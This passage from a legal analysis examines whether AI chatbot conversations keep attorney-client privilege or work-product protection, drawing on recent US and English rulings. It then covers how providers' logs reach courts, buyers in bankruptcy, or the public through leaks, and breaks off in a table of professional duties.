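Rakoff thought his third ground, the purpose of the conversations, was perhaps a closer question. Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude, so Rakoff asked whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He found that Heppner had not, because Claude disclaims giving legal advice. The evidence for this was Claude's reply to prosecutors that it was not a lawyer and could not provide formal legal advice. This is the weakest of the three grounds, because a model's answer to prosecutors is poor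 evidence of what a defendant had hoped to get from it, particularly when he came away with reports on his defence strategy.

Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but giving a lawyer a document that was not privileged when it was written does not make it privileged.

A footnote in the opinion is in some ways more worrying than the main ruling. Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed into Claude was privileged advice from his lawyers, typing it in waived the privilege, as telling "any other third party" would have done. On that view, a client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a chatbot to have it explained gives up privilege in what she pasted, though probably not in the rest of the file. In 1987 the Second Circuit, the appeal court above Rakoff's, held that Alan Dershowitz's book about his defence of Claus von Bülow waived privilege only for the conversations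 it disclosed.

Rakoff also rejected work product protection. He reasoned that it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it covers only documents that a lawyer made or requested, or that reveal the lawyer's strategy. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it. In 2021, a magistrate judge in the same district had held that the protection covers materials a party prepares without a lawyer's direction, but Rakoff disagreed. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the decision surprising. Heppner also relied on a criminal rule that lets defendants withhold documents they made for their own defence, but that rule governs the exchange of evidence before trial, and the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant.

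### If a lawyer tells the client to use the tool

Rakoff added that the outcome might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, which might then have functioned like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent". He was referring to the Kovel doctrine, which extends attorney-client privilege to some people who help a lawyer and client understand each other.

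Louis Kovel, an accountant at a firm of tax lawyers, refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients had said to him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. In 1961 the Second Circuit set the sentence aside. Judge Henry Friendly compared an accountant to an interpreter, because complicated accounts are like a foreign language to some lawyers. Attorney-client privilege can cover what a client confidentially tells an accountant in this role, if the purpose is to get legal advice from the lawyer. It does not apply if the client wants the accountant's own advice.

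Courts have kept the doctrine narrow. In 1999 the Second Circuit refused to apply it to a lawyer's talks with an investment banker about a proposed deal, because the banker was supplying new information rather than helping the lawyer understand what the client had said. In a 1995 case that Rakoff cites, a privilege claim failed partly because no record made at the time showed that the accountants were working on that task for the lawyer rather than, as usual, for the company.

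An AI tool fits the doctrine best when it is used as an interpreter. A lawyer might ask a client to use one to translate her messages, or to turn five years of bank statements into a timeline. Asking the tool for the best defence to a fraud charge fits badly, because the client is then getting advice from the tool. A short written instruction that names the tool and the task would provide the kind of record that was missing in 1995.

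A lawyer's instruction to use the tool would not make the exchange confidential, which Kovel also requires. If Rakoff is right about consumer terms, they undermine confidentiality just as much when a lawyer recommends the account. A lawyer who wants a client to use AI should therefore provide a business account with suitable terms, perhaps the firm's own.

### The rulings that protected AI conversations

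*Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026) reached a very different result on 10 February, the day of Heppner's hearing, though some articles date the order to 17 February. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan after her lawyers withdrew. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused, holding that the material was work product, which a person without a lawyer may claim, and that using ChatGPT had not waived that protection. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in ...".

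Those administrators would matter a good deal for attorney-client privilege, but they affect work product protection only if they are likely to pass the material to the opponent. Patti did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied. His ruling is famous, but it carries less weight because he had already rejected this request as too late and gave his views on AI only as an alternative reason.

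The fullest reasoning on this side is in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado decided on 30 March 2026. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing V2X for discrimination and retaliation. The company wanted to know which AI tool he was using, and he claimed that even the name was work product.

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell began with the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which protects what a party prepares and does not mention that a lawyer must be involved. Some courts had once limited the protection to lawyers, and a 1970 amendment extended it beyond them. On waiver, she compared AI tools with Gmail, whose users do not give up all privacy just because Google holds their messages. She also thought it highly unlikely that Morgan's conversations would reach V2X unless a court ordered it. But she made him name the tool, because he had not shown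 how the name would reveal his strategy.

She gave two reasons for distinguishing Heppner. First, it was a criminal case, and the civil rule expressly protects parties. Second, the defendant had acted independently of his lawyers, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. Both reasons are fair, but the first also means that Rakoff's view would be hard to defend in a federal civil case even if the party had a lawyer.

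One of her supporting arguments is weaker. She argued that users could reasonably expect some privacy because chatbots simulate empathy and encourage people to confide in them. This explains why people confide in chatbots. But con men also encourage people to confide in them, so the encouragement doesn't show that users are right to expect privacy.

Two state courts sided with Morgan in June. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the defendants wanted the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, an executive of the company suing them. According to Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant’s AI Conversations*, they argued that work product protection did not cover a non-lawyer's AI chats and that sharing information with ChatGPT had waived it. Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the conversations privately and rejected both arguments on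 3 June. The first argument was difficult because the Texas rule expressly covers material prepared by a party's employees. Texas Lawbook notes that he protected several of the conversations in a minute entry, which is not a final ruling.

The next day, Justice Rhonda Fischer decided *Assini v. Hayward* in Nassau County, New York. National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed an AI provider for the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to prepare his court papers. Fischer quashed the subpoenas. Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York*, a blog post by a company that sells legal research software, reports that she considered both federal approaches and chose Morgan's. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI could frustrate the litigation and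 "cannot go unfettered".

The run of protective rulings ended on 16 June with *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, in Massachusetts. The plaintiff's romantic partner had asked ChatGPT the questions at issue, and the judge refused to protect them or the answers. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool, but Not an Attorney* quotes the judge's remark that "AI is a tool not a person", by which the judge meant that a tool's output can't contain a lawyer's thinking. Patti had used almost the same words to reach the opposite result, because he meant that typing into a tool is not disclosure to anyone who matters.

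Both points can be true, but the second rules out only the extra protection for a lawyer's opinions. The Massachusetts and federal rules both define ordinary work product to include material prepared "for" a party, and a partner who researches the plaintiff's lawsuit is arguably doing it for the plaintiff. *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (Costello and Tierney, 2026) reads the court's opinion as hinting, though not holding, that documents a party makes alone could also go unprotected.

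| Who typed the prompts | Work product protection | No protection |
|---|---|---|
| A party without a lawyer | Warner, Morgan, Assini | |
| A party with a lawyer, or its executive | Tate | Heppner |
| A party's partner | | Shealy |

People without a lawyer have won every time, so the conflict is over people who have a lawyer and use AI without involving the lawyer. Tate is the better guide for civil cases, because the civil rules protect parties as well as lawyers. None of these rulings came from an appeal court, and other judges don't have to follow them. Appeal courts may take years to settle the matter, because the Supreme Court held in 2009 that a party ordered to hand over privileged documents usually has to wait until the case ends to appeal.

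### Whether the privacy policy should decide

Most critics of Heppner accept the result but object to the reasoning on confidentiality. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer. By also relying on the privacy policy, he threatened privilege for anything a client writes in cloud software, since Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal products have similar terms. They would instead ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged conversations, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

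It isn't so clear that Rakoff could have stopped at the point that an AI tool is not a lawyer. Curl and Kshirsagar say that notes on a legal pad would probably have been unprotected too if the FBI had seized them before Heppner handed them over. But the Second Circuit said in 2006 that a client's outline of what he wants to discuss with his lawyer, and then does discuss, seems to fit squarely within the privilege. So notes can apparently be privileged even if the client wrote them without a lawyer. Rakoff distinguished such notes from Heppner's material because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. His ruling on confidentiality therefore mattered to the outcome, and if it is wrong, Heppner had a better claim than his critics allow.

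Email is the obvious comparison. Lawyers and clients use it every day without losing privilege, even though Google and Microsoft can technically read the messages they carry and their terms let them disclose messages to the authorities in some circumstances. If such a term were enough to end confidentiality, hardly any email would be privileged. Under New York law, a communication does not lose its privilege solely because it travels electronically or because the people needed to deliver it may have access to its content. That state law did not apply in Heppner's federal criminal case, and it doesn't obviously cover a conversation with Claude, because Claude is not delivering the client's message to a lawyer.

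Curl and Kshirsagar also cite a 2024 ruling that Google's terms did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. Braswell used similar cases in Morgan but admitted that they belong to a different area of law, which concerns whether the police need a warrant to search. The FBI had a warrant in Heppner's case.

Cases about privileged conversations are a closer comparison, and in them the terms matter but do not always decide the outcome. In 2011 the Second Circuit held that a prisoner had no privilege in calls on a line that he knew the prison recorded. In 2010 New Jersey's Supreme Court protected emails that an employee had sent her lawyer from a personal, password-protected account on a company laptop, despite the employer's policy on monitoring. In a 2005 case about employees who write to their lawyers from work email, a New York bankruptcy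 court asked whether the employer banned personal use or monitored the account, whether others had a right of access, and whether the employee knew of these policies.

Under that approach, a chatbot's privacy policy would be one piece of evidence. A judge would also consider whether the user had turned off training, whether anyone at the provider had read the conversation or was likely to, and what the user understood. Heppner might still have lost. A client who had turned off training and asked for help with notes for her lawyer would have a much better case, though those facts might not matter under Rakoff's reasoning.

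Cloud storage is a good comparison for business accounts but a poorer one for consumer accounts. Google does not train on business customers' Workspace data by default, while the policy Rakoff cited allowed training in at least some circumstances. Curl and Kshirsagar recognise this difference and leave open whether a model memorising a document counts as disclosure. A model is unlikely to reproduce a document entered once, so permission to train seems a weak reason to end the privilege, even if it is a good reason for a lawyer to avoid the account.

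Defenders of the ruling think the comparison with storage misses what is different about a chatbot. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company serving courts, had argued in a legal journal that the machine is not an interlocutor. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* takes the opposite view. A chatbot replies and people confide in it, but the reply doesn't change who can read the text. If a client stores a letter with Microsoft and then asks Microsoft's assistant to summarise it, Microsoft holds the letter both before and after the request.

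A client who can afford a human expert may keep the privilege under Kovel, while one who uses a chatbot for the same work may lose it. Curl and Kshirsagar put the cost of a legal interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour and that of a forensic accountant at $300 to $500. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) likewise connects the question of privilege to people who cannot get a lawyer. This inequality is a serious objection, but Curl and Kshirsagar overstate it in their opening claim that a defendant who uses an AI translator loses the privilege. Rakoff did not decide that, and a translator chosen by the lawyer is the clearest case for his Kovel exception.

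### Orders restricting AI use on the other side's documents

During discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit gives documents to the other, a judge often issues a protective order limiting what the recipient may do with confidential ones. Work product protection covers a party's own preparation, but it does not entitle that party to put an opponent's trade secrets into a chatbot.

Morgan appeared to have put some of V2X's confidential information into an AI tool. Braswell thought that the existing protective order arguably covered this already, but both sides wanted a clearer one. V2X proposed a long clause that seemed to fit its own contracts with AI providers and named Google's Bard, a product that no longer existed under that name. Morgan proposed allowing any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms ruled out training and human review. Braswell found his version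 too vague and wrote her own. Under it, nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract:

- forbids it to store or use inputs to train or improve its model
- forbids it to disclose inputs to third parties, except where the service depends on it and they accept equally strict obligations
- lets the user delete all the confidential information on request

Anyone who relies on such a contract must keep written documentation of these terms.

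The clause is clearer than either side's draft, but it is unclear whether the first condition forbids all storage or only storage for training. If it forbids only storage for training, a provider could still keep a 30-day log to detect misuse. The third condition might still rule out that log if the customer can't have it deleted early. A firm using one of Anthropic's Covered Models under the standard retention rule should ask the judge or the other side before assuming that it complies.

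Braswell accepted that her order would bar most cheap AI tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage, since suitable accounts might be expensive or available only to organisations. She cautioned the parties against marking too many documents confidential. An open-weight model on Morgan's own computer would send nothing to a provider. Read literally, the clause might still forbid this because there would be no provider to sign the contract, but a judge would be very unlikely to enforce it that way.

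In her order, she found that a consumer chatbot was private enough for Morgan's notes but not for V2X's documents. These findings are consistent because the notes stay protected if they are unlikely to reach V2X, while the documents are confidential from everyone, including the chatbot's provider.

In Texas, Dorfman also treated privilege separately from the question of what a party had uploaded. He protected Tate's ChatGPT conversations but ordered him to identify every document from the other side that he had given the tool, according to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026). Whether Tate had broken the protective order remained open.

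Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* describes Morgan as one of two recent decisions on such clauses, so practice is still developing. The documentation requirement should add little work for a law firm, because a lawyer who has properly vetted the provider already has most of the documentation.

### Privilege in England

The British ruling known as *Munir* is harsher than Heppner but less well supported. The Upper Tribunal's remark on waiver in *UK and Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) comes from the first of two joined cases about false citations, which the tribunal decided in November 2025. While explaining a fake case, a solicitor mentioned that he had put Home Office decision letters and draft emails to clients into ChatGPT. The judges observed that this waived privilege.

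Nobody was trying to obtain the documents, so the tribunal did not need to decide the point and seems to have heard little argument on it. The Home Office had written the decision letters, so it is hard to see what privilege could have been lost in them. The solicitor's draft emails explaining those decisions to his clients are a better example.

English law is also less strict than American law about showing a privileged document to an outsider. A client can usually share one with a particular person in confidence and keep the privilege against everyone else. A provider's promise of confidentiality could therefore preserve privilege in England where an American court might find waiver. The promise would not help if the text had entered the public domain, as the tribunal thought it had, but text in a provider's log ordinarily has not.

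Sir Colin Birss, who heads the High Court division that handles much business litigation, was more cautious in his speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). He had asked ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder who broke his window. It explained the law, asked for more facts and offered a more precise view of his case. He said the whole exchange would be privileged if a lawyer had answered. The example is also a fair reply to Rakoff's finding that Claude does not give legal advice.

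Birss took no position on extending the privilege to chatbots, but he cited as an obstacle the UK Supreme Court's 2013 refusal to extend it to tax advice from accountants. Patent agents have privilege only because Parliament legislated for it. He added that there "may be more to be said" about what happens to text in public AI systems, but that nobody can assume it stays confidential.

England has a separate privilege for communications with third parties made mainly to prepare for litigation. The third party doesn't have to be a lawyer, so someone preparing her own case with a chatbot might try to rely on this privilege. She would still have to show that the conversation was confidential.

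### A lawyer's own use of a business tool

No American court appears to have decided the question that matters most to law firms: whether a lawyer gives up attorney-client privilege by putting a client's letter into a business AI account with good confidentiality terms.

The privilege should survive. Rakoff's three grounds don't apply here, because the letter was already a confidential communication between client and lawyer, the lawyer uploads it to give legal advice, and the contract restricts what the provider may do with it. Law firms already share privileged papers with copying services and document-review companies on similar terms. Birss said that if the lawyer has used a secure system, it is "hard to see" how privilege could suffer. He said this in a speech, but gave the sensible reason that lawyers have always been free to consult outside sources while preparing their advice.

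The best argument against this is Rakoff's footnote, which likens sharing text with Anthropic to sharing it with "any other third party". A lawyer's upload might seem to be a third-party disclosure too. But Rakoff was describing a client who had acted alone under consumer terms, and his remark about agents suggests that he would see a lawyer's use differently. An opponent could still cite a provider's right to have staff read flagged text, so a firm that can rule out human review would be in a stronger position.

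Lawyers' prompts have a better claim to work product protection than what Heppner wrote. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors suing over the use of their books to train ChatGPT attached examples of its summaries to their complaint. OpenAI demanded the rest of their prompts and ChatGPT's answers, including those that did not support the claim. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) describes the 2024 ruling, in which a federal judge in California protected the prompts and answers left out of the complaint. She treated the prompts as opinion work product because lawyers had written them and they showed how the lawyers thought about the case. The protection held even though the lawyers had typed the prompts into OpenAI's own product.

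Business-grade tools may not protect clients who use them without a lawyer, since Rakoff considered it fatal in Heppner that Claude was not a lawyer. A second National Law Review article is therefore too hopeful about contract terms. It says that Heppner depended on the consumer terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either would change the analysis. Suppose a manager asks her company's Copilot to summarise a memo from its general counsel. The summary repeats privileged advice inside a system that the company controls, so it probably shares the memo's privilege. If she asks Copilot whether she can lawfully dismiss an employee, no lawyer is involved, and even an excellent contract doesn't make the answer privileged. The answer might count as work product if the company already expected a lawsuit, at least in a court that follows Tate.

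Privilege belongs to the client, so if a lawyer discloses confidential material by using the wrong AI account, an American court may decline to find waiver because the client never authorised the disclosure. Or it may hold that the client is bound by what her lawyer did while representing her. If an associate pastes a client's confession into a personal chatbot account that lets the provider train on conversations, the firm has probably breached its duty of confidentiality, and it would then have to argue in court that the mistake did not waive the client's privilege.

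## When courts and others obtain records from the provider

A law firm or hospital can lose control of a client's text even if it chooses the right account and reads the contract carefully, because the provider holds a copy. A judge can order the provider to keep that copy or hand it over, and the firm's contract cannot prevent this. The provider may also go bankrupt and sell its data, or leave a database open to strangers. The fullest example is the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. Although the case isn't about professional secrets, the records involved probably include some.

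### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. They want to show that ChatGPT reproduces the articles, and the evidence is in users' conversations, some of which OpenAI was deleting. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep every conversation, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

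By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered it, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright. Some may have, but OpenAI also had to keep chats that users usually delete for other reasons, such as those about a divorce.

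OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the accounts that the order covered.

| Account | Did OpenAI train on it by default? | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opted out | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | No | Yes |
| API without zero data retention (ZDR) | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| API endpoints under a ZDR agreement | No | No |

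ChatGPT Team, since renamed ChatGPT Business, was OpenAI's plan for small organisations. A ten-lawyer firm that bought it had followed most of the bar's advice and was well protected against having its data used to train models. But for more than four months, OpenAI kept the conversations that the firm's lawyers thought they had deleted.

Enterprise customers were exempt because, according to OpenAI, the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them. Another judge could decide to include them. ZDR customers had firmer protection because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve, but even that protection is not absolute. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start keeping user data that its servers had previously held only briefly in memory. No court appears to have made a similar order against an AI provider.

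In October, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing preservation obligations. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September, except for accounts linked to a list of mostly obscure news websites. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. This exception therefore covered a lawyer working in Paris but not a New York lawyer with a client there.

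OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted that month were still awaiting permanent deletion when the order arrived. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not give this data to anyone "at this time". *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reported that by January 2026 the news organisations were asking for deleted chats as well.

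### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read the conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million out of the tens of billions that OpenAI held. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' work. By the plaintiffs' estimates, these would be 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations.

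Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that conversations reproducing an article are relevant to the newspapers' claim, and that all others are relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which relies partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. On that reasoning every conversation is relevant, even a lawyer's request for a summary of a client's lease.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers would not make the conversations harmless. Its software was not designed to remove private details that do not directly identify anyone, such as source code, a trading strategy or a medical history. The company noted that after AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one of them. It also complained that the Times had so far kept its own staff's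 AI conversations out of the case by citing the same kind of private information.

OpenAI was defending its own interests as well as its users', but it was right about de-identification. Removing the name from the whistleblower's interview notes, for instance, would not hide who the employee was.

Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. She had relied on the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting the plaintiffs' use of the logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that Stein found no authority requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

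OpenAI's best precedent was a 2010 appeal ruling that a judge should not have ordered the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting it to the relevant ones. Judge Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, while ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI (quoted in Pearl Cohen, *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, 2026).

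This distinction is reasonable for someone typing in their own secrets. It is much weaker for a lawyer's client, who disclosed nothing to OpenAI and may not know that her lawyer did. Rakoff also seems to have stretched the ruling when he cited it in *Heppner* to show that AI users lack substantial privacy interests. Stein had found users' interests weaker than those of people whose calls were secretly recorded, and Wang had called users' privacy concerns "sincere".

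In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of 78 million and 10 million logs, again after removing identifying details. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes the order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the conversations predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

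If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and the first sample was random, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of being included. A firm whose lawyers had held 1,000 conversations on consumer accounts would have had a roughly 63% chance of having at least one in the sample. The plaintiffs picked the sample from a list of metadata, so it may not have been random, but the risk to such a firm was still far higher than the risk to any single conversation.

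Turning off training made no difference to any of this. An Enterprise account would have kept a client's file out of the first sample, because the order covered only consumer conversations. Wang had told the parties to use classifiers and other information that did not reveal the text of API logs. A contractual promise of notice, which bar committees recommend, would probably have helped little, because a provider may not regard an order for 20 million conversations as a demand for any particular customer's data. Once the provider has removed the names, nobody can easily tell whose conversations are in the sample.

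Anthropic also had to produce a sample of five million records of prompts and answers, in a case brought by music publishers, though OpenAI says that Anthropic had offered to do so. Data Privacy and Security Insider advises customers to make sure that their contracts cover what the provider keeps, for how long, and how it would de-identify and produce the data if a court required it. The terms on retention matter most, because a provider cannot hand over text that it no longer has.

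### Demands for one person's conversations

Police and litigants more often want one person's conversations. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

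A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, saying that their platforms had harmed his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. A partner at the firm representing him said the messages did not affect the outcome, but a defendant could plausibly use such a remark. Any client who sues over an injury could face the same demand for chat records.

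Government demands are increasing from a low level. According to its transparency data, OpenAI disclosed information from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. This was about one account for every ten million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. The figure does not show how often OpenAI handed over conversations rather than just account details, and the company has not said how often it reports users to the police on its own initiative.

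OpenAI does make such reports. In Florida it contacted the FBI about a man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. He was sending her anonymous messages, and in August 2026 he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The report may well have protected her. But such reports could put a lawyer or a psychiatrist in a difficult position if a summary of a client's threats leads the provider to call the police. The ABA's rules allow a lawyer to reveal a confidence to prevent a death, but leave the decision to the lawyer, who knows the client. A reviewer at OpenAI may make that decision first, without knowing the client. An arrangement that rules out human review prevents this.

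The main federal law protecting stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2026) argues that the Act requires police to get a warrant for users' prompts and a model's answers. The Act also generally bars the companies it covers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, even under a subpoena, so litigants have to ask the user instead. If the Act does not cover chatbots, it does not stop providers from giving chats to private litigants, though the Constitution may still require police to get a warrant.

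A warrant normally names an account. In a reverse search, the police instead ask a company to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase, and the law professor Paul Ohm expects them to try this with chatbots. According to Stanford CIS, he thinks the Act probably does not authorise such searches and that they probably violate the Constitution. Defence lawyers have a particular reason to hope he is right, because a search for everyone who asked a chatbot about a murder victim's last movements could identify a lawyer as well as the murderer.

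A notice clause is valuable against a demand for one account's records, unless a court has ordered the provider to stay silent. Keeping the logs in the firm's own cloud storage is better, because the police or an opponent then have to come to the firm. Neither measure protects copies that the client keeps. The FBI found Heppner's conversations in his home and did not need Anthropic's help. A lawyer cannot solve this problem by telling a client to delete old chats once a lawsuit is likely, because that may be destruction of evidence. The client has to choose short retention before there is a dispute.

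### The Tumbler Ridge logs

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. Her conversations are central to the case, and OpenAI wanted the court to keep them secret.

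Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). On 8 December she ordered the release of the logs, with narrow redactions. The conversations about making explosives and other weapons are to be withheld while the two sides work out a proposal for sealing them.

Documents that litigants exchange before trial usually stay private, but the American public has a strong claim to see what litigants file with a court. OpenAI therefore needed specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and Corley found none. She thought a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate because the press had already published much of the material. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it.

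OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley held that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That is narrower than holding that the Act does not apply, and another judge could reach a different conclusion after fuller argument. Litigants who want chat logs from providers will still cite her ruling.

A lawyer's client is in a better position than this user, who is dead and whose conversations are the subject of the lawsuit. If a client's file ended up in such a case, the most useful contract term would again be one requiring notice. Corley observed that the motions had been pending for more than a month without any person or body from British Columbia asserting a privacy interest. A firm that knew about the motion could ask her to redact its client's name and anything privileged. Turning off training would not help, and a protective order between the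 litigants would not stop the judge from unsealing what they had filed.

With zero data retention, the provider would have had no logs to release. But the victims' families would also have lost their best evidence of what ChatGPT told the attacker, so a rule that providers should keep nothing would sometimes protect a provider from claims by people it had harmed. This is a better argument for limiting zero data retention on consumer accounts than on a law firm's, because the firm keeps its own records, which a court can order it to produce.

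### When the provider goes bankrupt

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company still planned to auction its platform and users' chats together.

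On 24 November California announced that 42 attorneys general had asked the court to reject the plan. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* counts 41 states and the District of Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), citing California's press release, reports that the data came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included chat histories linked to users' profiles and risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

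Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information. The attorneys general also had reason to worry about who would get the data, because the only bidder the company had disclosed was set up the day before it was chosen (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needs the court's approval. The company says the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

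American bankruptcy law limits a bankrupt company's ability to sell personal information in breach of its privacy policy, but a judge can approve such a sale after weighing the circumstances. This limit covers only information that people gave the company while getting something for personal, family or household use, so documents that a law firm uploaded for its work seem to fall outside it. The firm could claim damages if the sale broke its contract, but it would probably have to share whatever money was left with the other creditors.

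By contrast, under the ABA's Model Rule 1.17, a lawyer who sells a practice must sell to another lawyer or law firm, and each client must get written notice and 90 days to object or collect the file. A deployer could ask a provider for similar terms, such as notice before any sale and deletion of its data on request. A bankrupt provider may not keep that promise, so the deployer should also delete data it no longer needs while the provider is solvent. A promise not to train on the data does not address what a buyer may do with it, but zero data retention (ZDR) leaves little for a buyer to acquire.

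### Leaks

Providers can also expose text by accident. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz took only minutes to find a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that was open on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including readable chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Nobody has shown that criminals found it first.

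A contract forbidding DeepSeek to train on a client's text would not have prevented this exposure, and neither would a promise of confidentiality, since the company presumably did not mean to publish the text. Deleting old conversations would have reduced the number exposed, if DeepSeek also removed them from its logs. An outside security audit might have found the open database, so clients have good reason to ask for a recent audit report before signing up.

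Suppliers are another weak point. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. The data included some API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers. ZDR would not have protected these details because it covers the text customers send, not their account records. The danger was that a lawyer would receive a convincing fake email from "OpenAI" asking them to log in. A clause requiring prompt notice of breaches, including those at suppliers, would have given the firm a chance to warn its staff.

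## What these rules require of a professional who deploys AI

Each profession made its own rules, but they overlap enough to give one list of duties for any professional who deploys an AI tool. The last two columns separate what a deployer can check from what it must take on trust.

| Duty | Basis for lawyers; for doctors | What providers do to help or hinder | Deployer can check | Deployer must trust |
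|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know where the text goes | Competence; HIPAA's subcontractor rule | Lists of services and suppliers help; unnamed plugins hinder | Which tools it has connected | What happens inside the provider |
| Sort information by sensitivity | Comment 18; minimum necessary rule | Tools that take in a whole mailbox hinder | What it uploads | Nothing |
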